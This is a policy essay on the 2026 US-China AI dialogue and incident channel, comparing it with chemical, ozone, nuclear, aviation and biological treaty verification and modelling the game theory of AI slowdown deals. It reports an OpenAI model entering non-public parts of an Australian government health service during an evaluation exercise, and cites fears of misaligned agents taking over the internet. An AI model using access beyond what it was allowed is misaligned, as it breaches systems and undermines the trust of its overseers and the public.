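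Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later produced the agreement, and each government published its own version. The American version is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passage. The Chinese version is the seventh of eight items in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

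| Point | American version | Chinese version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
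| Incident channel | Agreed to set one up for "SI incidents" | Agree to set one up for "AI incidents" |

The American and Chinese versions differ only slightly. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI, and the White House claimed that both sides had agreed to use it, but China's version does not. It matters more that each text covers the whole subject in three sentences and gives no details of how the channel would work.

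Both versions use the word "agree", which the State Department advises its negotiators to avoid when they want no legal obligation. But issuing separate summaries is an unusual way to make a treaty, and probably neither government meant to make one. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, described a somewhat broader purpose for the dialogue than exchanging views. Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) quotes him as saying that the leaders would use it to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

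### What would set off an alert

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at once that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. As of 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents either government should report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

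A case from June 2026 shows why the threshold is hard to set. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The United States and China might count this as a serious incident because the model entered a government system without permission. They might also ignore it because the known harm was small and did not affect China. If it did count, OpenAI would have to tell the US government, which would then have to tell China, a rival, about a failure at a leading American company.

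Christopher LaRoche worries in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A government whose system fails in this way has a selfish reason to warn the other side, since it does not want retaliation over an accident. The channel could therefore help even though nobody can verify what passes through it. Governments are less likely to use it to report incidents that are merely embarrassing or that reveal how advanced a secret model is.

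玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, raises some of the same questions. It proposes that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if a government fails to report one. The commentary also argues that reporting would help regulators learn, because they cannot see how risks are changing without a collection of past cases. People involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that time had been very short in September and that the two sides planned to work on specifics in November.

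Neither government can currently check whether the other is using the channel honestly. If China reported no problems, the United States could not tell whether nothing had gone wrong or Chinese officials had decided not to disclose a problem. China would have the same doubt about the United States. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could hinder even those.

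### What happened in November

Trump and Xi next met in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. On 10 November, before the meeting, Bessent said that it would advance the dialogue and that the two sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement had mentioned neither topic.

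Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against safety risks from AI and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). That official account mentions neither the incident channel nor any guardrails.

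The next day Bessent described a further agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then spoke more narrowly of "major military actions" and of not launching a major operation without a human. The narrower promise would be met if a general approved an operation and machines then chose every target. China's account contains only Xi's general remark about human control, so Bessent's version is weak evidence of a shared commitment. Biden and Xi had publicly made a more specific agreement in 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

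There is no public confirmation that officials held the promised November exchange as a separate meeting. On 24 November, the caption to Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the exchange as due that month. The leaders' conversation may have been the exchange, or officials may have met privately. Either way, the public result was a general wish for guardrails and a disputed amount of agreement about weapons. Abiri's article suggests a more concrete next topic: what developers must do before they release a system.

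ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported in September that the two militaries also plan to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication. The memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel if an AI incident looked like an attack. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Who wants a binding treaty?

The United States opposes strong international regulation. On the day he endorsed minimum guardrails, Trump also told the APEC meeting that he opposed strong rules to control AI and would not allow them. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. Bessent justifies this position by saying that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three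 days before the Shenzhen meeting, the administration further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including access through rented data centres abroad.

This leaves room for alerts, talks and perhaps narrow rules on weapons, but much less for a treaty that would slow American companies, unless the administration came to believe that China would slow down too.

China's official language is much friendlier to international governance. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) supports discussions within the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI. Asked about an American agreement with nine other countries on AI supply chains, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and criticised closed, exclusive groups (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). China has an obvious interest in that principle because American chip controls target China.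 Neither statement commits China to limit its own developers or admit foreign inspectors, and a safety treaty would probably need at least one of those.

The EU has accepted more binding law on AI than any other government, through its AI Act and its ratification of the Council of Europe convention. The convention protects people's rights but does not limit how powerful a model may become, so the EU's ratification is not evidence that it would support such a limit.

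UN bodies have called for stronger measures on autonomous weapons than on civilian AI. In *A New Agenda for Peace* (2023), Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding ban by 2026 on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control or oversight. Governments will miss that date, since their experts now have until 2028. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's expert advisory body considered an international agency for civilian AI with monitoring and enforcement powers, but did not recommend creating one at that stage.

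## How have earlier treaties bound private industry?

Governments have used treaties to control what private companies do with chemicals, refrigerants, uranium and aircraft. The Chemical Weapons Convention is probably the best model for an AI treaty with inspections, because it covers thousands of commercial plants whose owners have no interest in weapons. It took effect in 1997, and nearly every country has joined. Under the treaty, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague inspects plants that governments have declared.

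### Which chemical companies have to report

The convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it appears on the convention's lists. In February 2026 five European governments said that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a frog toxin that is not listed. The OPCW's Director-General replied that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people counts as a chemical weapon (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026).

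The lists serve a narrower purpose. They determine which companies have to report to their governments and admit inspectors.

| Category | What it contains | Main controls | Industry inspections in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1 | Nerve and blister agents, and other chemicals with very few peaceful uses | Licences, and at most one tonne per country | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Riskier chemicals with some commercial uses | Reports on production, processing, consumption and trade | 49 |
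| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry often makes in large quantities | Reports on production and trade | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | Most compounds of carbon | Reports from plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes if the compound contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 130 |

Most industry inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention take place at plants that make none of the chemicals on its three schedules. Some of these plants could switch to making weapons, and the lower limit of 30 tonnes applies to chemicals containing elements common in nerve and blister agents.

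An AI treaty could copy this structure by broadly banning certain conduct and setting a technical threshold for who has to report. But an AI compute threshold would need revising far more often than governments have revised the chemical lists. They first added to the lists after the 2018 Novichok nerve agent poisonings in Salisbury, England, and the change took effect in 2020, 23 years after the convention did.

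Britain applies the Chemical Weapons Convention to companies through the Chemical Weapons Act, passed in 1996. A national authority in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Companies and universities tell the authority what they made in the past year and what they expect to make in the next. The authority sends the OPCW its report on the past year within 90 days of the year's end, and the forecasts 60 or 90 days before the new year starts. Anyone who wants to make, hold or use a Schedule 1 chemical needs a licence. Eleven organisations received one in 2025, and two of those licences allowed production.

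### What happens in a routine inspection

A routine inspection checks whether a plant is doing what its government declared. For most plants, the OPCW gives five days' notice and the visit lasts up to a day. For Schedule 2 plants, it gives two days' notice and inspectors may stay for up to four days. They tour the plant, compare its equipment and records with the declaration, and sometimes take samples.

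These visits are rare for any one company. Inspectors made six visits to British plants in the "other organic chemicals" category in 2024, when 69 organisations had submitted declarations, and three in 2025, when 66 had. At those rates, an organisation would receive a visit on average about once every 12 to 22 years.

Such long gaps between inspections are workable under the convention partly because it has other checks. Exporting and importing countries both report trade in scheduled chemicals, so the OPCW can compare their figures. Converting a plant to make weapons also takes time and may leave residues. At that rate of inspection, an AI developer could complete many month-long training runs between visits. Inspectors would have to visit AI developers far more often or leave recording equipment in place.

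The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025. According to the UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026), the OPCW planned 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, and Britain wants to restore the level of 241. In March 2026 the OPCW warned that poor security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent it from completing the 2026 plan.

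By late November, the organisation lacked a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full share (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). The new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operational activities would pause in December. An AI inspectorate with the same funding rules would have a worse problem, because the country that paid the most would probably also have the most data centres to inspect, and could weaken the inspections by paying late.

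### Managed access

Chemical companies worried that inspectors would learn their recipes and pass them to competitors. The convention's answer is managed access, a set of rules that let the inspected side hide sensitive things as long as it helps inspectors confirm compliance in some other way. The host can:

- remove confidential papers from offices
- cover equipment and displays
- log off computers
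- restrict chemical analysis to whether a listed substance is present
- have inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random instead of seeing all of them.

The restriction on analysis is perhaps the cleverest of these. A full analysis of a sample could show inspectors how a company makes a profitable drug, but if they test only for sarin, they learn almost nothing about an honest company.

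The convention sets out these measures for inspections that one state demands of another, but routine visits have similar protections. Many Schedule 2 plants have a standing agreement that settles in advance what inspectors may see. According to the OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), the organisation also has strict rules for the information inspectors bring back, and it considers those rules essential because the inspections are so intrusive.

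Some governments wanted more protection than the convention offered. The 1998 US law implementing it allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and prohibited inspectors from taking samples out of the country. Congress would probably want the same exceptions in an AI treaty, and a rival could then demand them too.

### Inspections that nobody has requested

Any party can ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another party's territory, declared or not. The inspected state cannot refuse these challenge inspections, although it can use managed access. The OPCW's executive council can block a request only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. Inspectors may arrive in the country 12 hours after giving notice, but the host can keep them outside the site's perimeter for up to four and a half days after they arrive.

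No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. Requesting one amounts to accusing another state, which is a serious diplomatic step, and if the inspectors found nothing, the accuser would look foolish and might face a request in return. The right to request one may still deter some cheating. But OPCW staff cannot start an investigation unless a state asks, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025).

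Syria shows how much a government can hide from inspectors who mainly check declarations. It joined the convention in 2013, and by 2014 the OPCW had verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile. But President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons, as Koblentz recounts in *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026). After Assad fell, the new government let inspectors look further, and they now believe more than 100 sites may have been connected to the weapons programme. In August 2026 they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Syria had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

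Evidence can be lost even when the host government cooperates. In August 2025, OPCW inspectors learned of 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a Syrian military base and asked the authorities to keep them in place. Security problems delayed the visit until January 2026. By then the cylinders were gone, reportedly to a local scrapyard, where the team saw parts that might have come from them.

### Why the chemical industry went along

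The Chemical Weapons Convention required fairly little of most companies. Makers of plastics and pesticides did not sell sarin, so the ban took away none of their products. They had to complete paperwork and accept inspections, and in exchange the industry could distance itself from chemical weapons.

Companies also helped design the rules. Industry representatives advised the negotiators in Geneva during the 1980s, and at a conference in Canberra in 1989 they publicly supported a ban. Governments held trial inspections at working plants from the late 1980s, years before the text was final. Plant managers learned what inspectors needed to see, and negotiators found out which draft rules didn't work.

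Companies also had a trade reason to support the convention, which forbids parties to trade Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals with countries that stay out. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the main American chemical industry association lobbied in favour and warned that staying out could cost its members as much as $600 million a year in exports.

### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Each government collects figures from its producers and traders, reports national totals, and uses quotas or licences to keep companies within the country's limit. The treaty has no inspectors. It defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so nobody has to track individual refrigerators.

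The protocol also restricts trade in these chemicals with non-parties, so a country that stayed out would gradually lose its suppliers and export markets. A fund set up in 1990 helped poorer members pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

Industry initially opposed controls on CFCs. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's supply, spent years disputing the need for strict limits. In 1986 it came out in favour of international limits, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. The scientific evidence had become stronger, American companies feared strict national rules that foreign competitors would escape, and DuPont was well placed to sell the substitutes. Historians disagree about how much each reason mattered.

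Cheating did occur. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. They used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. Outsiders could discover the problem without inspecting factories because they could measure the gas in the atmosphere. Secret AI training releases nothing comparable, although a large data centre uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat.

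### Nuclear safeguards

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires states without nuclear weapons to put all their nuclear material under the supervision of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The system resembles financial auditing. Plant operators measure the uranium and plutonium that enter, leave and stay in each area, and their government reports the figures. Inspectors compare the records with the material and use seals and cameras to check that nobody moves it between visits.

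IAEA inspections worked well for declared nuclear material but badly for anything undeclared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council discovered that Iraq, a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, where IAEA inspectors had regularly checked the declared material but had little right to look around the other buildings.

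A state that accepts the Additional Protocol of 1997 must report much more of its nuclear industry than standard safeguards require, including uranium mines, research that involves no nuclear material, and factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can also visit many more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. About 140 states have the protocol in force, but joining is voluntary. An AI treaty could require similarly broad reporting from the start, covering chips, cooling equipment and construction as well as training runs.

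Commercial secrecy has also complicated nuclear inspections. In 2004 Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant and would not let inspectors see them. As a compromise, Brazil let inspectors examine the pipes and connections around the machines. A similar approach may suit AI, where a company could refuse to show its code but still let inspectors measure what goes into and out of the system.

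Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that states accepted such intrusive and unprecedented international control because they believed strongly in the danger of nuclear war. The analysis assumes that parties to an AI agreement would take AI about as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s. That is plausible if they are already negotiating limits, but it does not describe the current American position.

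The nuclear bargain is also unequal, because the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept IAEA inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. An agreement on frontier AI would have to put its heaviest controls on those two countries, because their companies lead the field. IAEA safeguards are therefore much better evidence that leading states can get others to accept inspection than that they will accept it themselves.

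### Civil aviation

Aviation treaties leave companies almost entirely to national regulators. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets minimum safety standards. Each state then certifies its own airlines, pilots and aircraft, and other states generally have to accept those certificates if the standards behind them meet ICAO's minimum. Since 1999 ICAO has audited the states to check whether they have adequate laws and enough qualified inspectors, and whether those inspectors fix the problems they find.

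The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) cannot ground an airline, but other governments can act on its findings. In 2015 it reported a serious safety concern about Thailand's regulator. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding new flights, and the United States later downgraded the country's safety rating. Because their regulator's weakness hurt them, the airlines had a reason to want better regulation.

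The same arrangement appeals to some designers of AI treaties because foreign auditors would not need to enter companies. But the auditors would have to check whether a regulator applies good standards. Engineers know a great deal about why aircraft wings fail, while good standards for frontier AI barely exist.

Foreign governments also have less power over an AI developer than over an airline, which has to land in their countries to do business there. A developer can do dangerous work entirely at home before it sells anything abroad, so the damage may already have happened by the time another government blocks its app. Countries that supply chips could apply pressure earlier, as long as the developer still needs their chips.

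### The biological protocol that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without a verification system. Governments began negotiating one in 1995 and by 2001 had a draft protocol of about 200 pages. The draft would have required states to declare certain laboratories and production plants, allow short visits to randomly chosen sites among them, and accept investigations when another state suspected a violation.

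The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001 and declined to negotiate further on the basis of that text. Its representative, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would put national security and confidential business information at risk while doing little to catch violators. American drug companies had opposed random visits for years because a competitor could learn a lot from which microbe strain a company used or how the company grew it. The US government also wanted to protect its own biodefence research.

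Supporters replied that the draft already limited the number of visits and gave the host wide control over access. But these limits made the other half of the American complaint harder to answer, because restricted visits provide weaker evidence of compliance. Other governments did not adopt the protocol without the United States.

The United States rejected a proposed inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, only four years after ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention. A general dislike of inspections therefore cannot fully explain the rejection, even allowing for a change of president. Biology is harder to inspect because a small sample of a dangerous microbe can grow into a large amount within days, and a vaccine plant uses much of the same equipment as a weapons plant. A violator could clean the equipment before a visit and start again afterwards. The chemical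 industry had also spent a decade helping to design rules it could accept, while the drug companies never gave the biological protocol comparable support.

### How does AI compare?

The table is a rough judgement of how far each industry met five conditions that could make a treaty easier.

| Condition | Chemicals | Ozone | Nuclear | Aviation | Biology | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
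| Few producers | No | Yes | Yes | Few aircraft makers, many airlines | No | Yes, for now |
| Visible materials | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Chips yes, computations no |
| Cheap substitutes | Not needed | For most uses | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Only for some uses |
| Industry support | Strong | Late but strong | Mostly | Strong | Weak in the United States | Conditional |
| Tolerable loss of secrecy | Yes, with managed access | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No, for the United States | Uncertain |

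Five cases are too few to prove much, but the chemical convention shows that a treaty can work with thousands of producers. Visible materials, industry support and tolerable secrecy seem to matter more than the number of producers, since all three were present in the four agreements that governments adopted and largely absent in the one they did not adopt.

Few companies make the leading AI chips or models at present, which favours a treaty, but that could change. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train one large model across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then have to cover small sites as well as large ones. They also assume rapid progress in algorithms, which would allow more companies to develop dangerous capabilities.

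AI chips are only partly comparable to uranium. Both are physical things that factories make in limited quantities, so inspectors can count them. But nuclear accounting relies on material not vanishing. If ten kilograms enter a plant and nine come out, someone has to explain the missing kilogram. A chip stays in the same rack whether its task was legal or illegal, and it keeps no physical trace of either. A thief can also copy a model's weights without anything going missing.

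Harack and colleagues see verifying rules about what a computer may compute as the main new problem. They consider agreements to share AI chips or knowledge roughly as easy to verify as earlier deals on technologies such as civilian nuclear energy. In their view, states can't yet reliably verify each other's compliance with rules on computation, though a few years of serious work could change that for data centres. Accounting for each chip's working time may be the closest equivalent to weighing uranium, since a chip can do only a limited number of operations in a day.

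Whether companies would have cheap substitutes depends on what the treaty forbids. A treaty that required safety tests and banned a few dangerous uses would resemble the Chemical Weapons Convention, since companies could keep selling nearly everything they sell now. A cap on training compute would be closer to the Montreal Protocol, except that developers would have no obvious replacement to sell. Smaller specialised models could do some of the same tasks, but a company whose business depends on having the most capable general model would lose its main advantage. In a related comparison, Finke describes AI as combining the extinction risk of nuclear and biological weapons with the lost economic benefits typical of environmental rules.

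Leading AI developers support a pause on condition that their rivals stop too. This looks a little like DuPont's position in 1986, when it preferred a common limit on CFCs to rules that would hurt only American firms. DuPont had substitutes to switch to, so its example is better evidence that common rules help win industry support than that AI companies would accept a long halt.

The trial inspections of the 1980s are easier to copy. An AI company could let a mixed team of foreign and domestic inspectors try to check one narrow claim about one data centre, using dummy workloads so that the team saw nothing valuable. This would not need a treaty. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation between rivals and concludes that workable arrangements will need more testing and the involvement of governments and industry. Trials could also show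 that a proposed method doesn't work before a treaty depends on it.

Managed access, which lets chemical plants protect secrets during inspections, would only partly work in data centres. Inspectors could choose racks at random, much as they choose buildings in a chemical plant. But logging off the computers would defeat the purpose, because inspectors have come to check them. The secrets are also unusually easy to take. A competitor with a description of a chemical process still has to build a plant, while a copy of a frontier model's weights is most of the finished product. If armed forces and intelligence agencies run their own work on the same chips, the inspected government may have as much to hide as the company.

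The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles is a more encouraging example. Harack and colleagues note that new ways of verifying missiles helped make it possible. Soviet and later Russian inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of a private contractor's rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah, while Americans did the same at a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia. Each team could check vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but could not move freely through the factory. The arrangement worked because missiles, unlike a model's weights, are too large for a person to carry out unnoticed.

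## When can rivals rely on an AI agreement?

The missile inspectors at Magna and Votkinsk did not have to trust the factories they monitored. An AI agreement would need similar inspections that work without trust. Many people at the leading developers now want the option of slowing down, but hardly any company or government will slow down while its rivals carry on.

### Offers to slow down together

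On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately "pacing" automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The number of signatories rose from 1,171 to at least 1,324, the count the programmer Simon Willison recorded.

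The signatories wrote that competition puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. Leo Gao of OpenAI added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes endorsements from two of the companies. OpenAI said that the world may at some point need to pace AI, and that it hoped to help the US government and other developers build the means to do so. Anthropic said that its own research pointed to the same need. By the article's count, the signatories made up only 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

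Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for much stronger limits, complained that the signatories had played down the danger. He pointed out that a phrase like "emerging risks" could mean this summer's hacking incidents or the end of humanity. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, said on the day his own chief scientist signed that rival developers' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

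In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei went further, arguing that developers must improve their models more slowly and proposing three steps. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, and democratic governments would then try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, but the other two need rivals to take part. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei again rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, and wanted to coordinate with China while keeping export controls.

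A conditional offer commits a company to nothing until its rivals accept, so these statements are fairly weak evidence of what the companies would do. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI came close to agreeing to stress-test each other's public models earlier in 2026. If two companies in the same city find even that difficult, a joint slowdown will be much harder.

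Competition law may forbid companies to agree among themselves on how fast to develop a product, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination will need government support. But a government can order all of its companies to slow down at once and punish any that don't, while no authority can do the same to the United States and China.

### Two versions of the race

Vice President JD Vance was asked whether the United States would pause if the risks of AI became intolerable. He said he did not know, because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* calls this the assurance dilemma, in which a deal may suit both sides but neither can be sure that the other will keep it.

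The difficulty of the dilemma depends on what each side wants. The table shows one state's score for each combination of choices, under two assumptions about its preferences. Higher scores are better, and the rival's scores mirror these. The numbers are illustrative.

| State A | State B | A's score if cheating is tempting | A's score if shared restraint is best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slows | Slows | 3 | 3 |
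| Races | Slows | 4 | 2 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 1 |
| Slows | Races | 0 | 0 |

When cheating is tempting, A does better by racing whatever B does. It scores 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and score 1, although both would have scored 3 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, because each side would break its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own.

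When shared restraint is the best outcome for both governments, A will slow down if it is confident enough that B will too. Suppose A scores 3 if both slow down, 2 if only B does, 1 if both race, and 0 if only A slows down. If A thinks B will slow down with probability c, slowing down gives A an average score of 3c, and racing gives it 2c + (1 − c), or c + 1. Slowing down is better when c is above one half. If falling behind is a disaster, with a score of −3 instead of 0, A needs to be more than 80% confident. Two governments that both prefer restraint can therefore still end up racing if they aren't confident enough in each other.

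Whether the United States and China would be tempted to cheat on an AI agreement depends on what their leaders expect the winner of an AI race to get. They would be tempted if they expected a lasting military lead, but would have no reason to cheat if they expected an AI system that the winner could not control. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. There is some sign that Beijing sees the danger. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official Chinese statements, including one that calls for measures to keep risks from going "beyond human control". But a government can make such statements without intending to restrain itself, so one that wants restraint still has to guess whether its rival does.

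The real payoffs are also less symmetrical than those in the table. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI compute but a research lead of only a few months. Parrack concludes that the United States could slow its research and still keep its larger advantage, which is in compute. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. If both papers are right, the United States would lose less by slowing alone than Vance fears.

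Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. China seems especially likely to raise this objection to Amodei's combination of a slowdown and export controls. His company, Anthropic, argued in May 2026 that democracies must lead in AI development, so Chinese officials have reason to wonder whether a slowdown is meant to lock in that lead.

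### How likely must detection be?

Verification can help in both versions of the race. It reassures a state that prefers restraint, and it can deter one that would like to cheat. A simple calculation shows how good verification has to be to deter cheating.

Let G be what a state gains if it cheats and nobody notices, and L what it loses if others catch it, both compared with keeping the agreement. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. It does not pay when that figure is below zero, which happens when:

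p > G / (G + L)

If a cheater gains 10 when undetected and loses 5 when caught, the threshold is 10/15, so inspectors have to catch cheating more than two times in three to deter it. If the loss is 30, the threshold falls to 10/40, and they only have to catch it more than one time in four. Severe penalties can therefore make up for mediocre inspections. The threshold depends only on the size of the gain relative to the loss, so the choice of units doesn't matter.

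This is encouraging for negotiators who can't get perfect verification, but three things can spoil it.

- **The prize may be enormous.** A leader who believes that winning the race brings permanent supremacy might put G at 1,000. With a loss of 30, detection would then have to be about 97% certain.
- **Others may not respond.** If they punish only half of the violations they detect, the chance of detection has to double. With a loss of 30 it rises from 25% to 50%. With a loss of 5 no inspection system is good enough, because even certain detection leads to punishment only half the time and the formula requires two thirds.
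- **Alarms can be false.** A harsh automatic penalty might fall on a state whose data centre merely behaved oddly, and states that intend to comply may refuse to sign up for that.

The second problem gets too little attention. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to detect secret computing, does not specify what response would deter a violation. Under the default rules for treaties, the other parties could suspend the agreement, which would put everyone back in the race. In the first version of the payoff table, a cheater would then lose 2 points if caught (from 3 to 1) and gain 1 if not, so the chance of detection would have to exceed one in three to deter cheating. But a cheater that had built up a head start before the agreement collapsed would lose less. Salib's trade threat is one way to increase that loss.

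For a company, the government sets L through fines, withdrawal of a licence or prosecution of executives, and it can raise those penalties without asking a rival government. This is another reason an agreement that works through national law might constrain companies more than it constrains the states that signed it.

### How quickly must others respond?

Rivals can rely on an AI agreement only if they can detect a violation and respond to it before the violator gains a decisive advantage.

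Suppose a secret project needs six months to pull decisively ahead. Inspectors find it after two months, and the other governments take three more to agree on a response and carry it out. That takes five months in total, so the agreement holds. If AI systems that do research cut the project to four months, the agreement fails, even though inspectors still find it after two.

Repeated checks raise the chance of detection but take time. If each monthly check has a 25% chance of finding a violation, the chance of finding it within four months is about 68%, just over the threshold for a gain of 10 and a loss of 5. That assumes the checks are independent, which is optimistic, because inspectors who overlook a hidden building in March will probably overlook it in April.

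Nobody knows how long it would take to gain a decisive advantage. If the American research lead is only a few months, as Parrack estimates, a few months of secret work could erase it, although China would still have far less compute. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet. This is one executive's guess about a different danger, but it suggests that governments would have to plan for responses in weeks or months.

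Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, conclude from a mathematical model that if monitoring were perfect and revealed only whether the other side was complying, a deal would be possible however fast that side could arm. The monitoring state would learn of cheating at once and could respond as well as it could without a deal. For AI, this holds only if keeping the agreement leaves a state equally ready to respond. A country whose companies have broken up their training teams and rented out their chips will need time to start again, so the speed at which a rival could arm probably matters more than the model implies.

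### What inspectors learn by accident

Coe and Vaynman built their model to explain why arms control almost never happens. They argue that fear of cheating can't fully explain this, because a state can always prove it is complying by letting inspectors go anywhere. But inspectors with that access also learn things that help their own side in a war or an arms race. For example, a visit to a military base can confirm that it holds no banned weapons and also show how best to attack it.

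Inspections must therefore reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep to the deal. If making cheating unattractive requires revealing more than this limit allows, no deal is possible, however much both sides would save.

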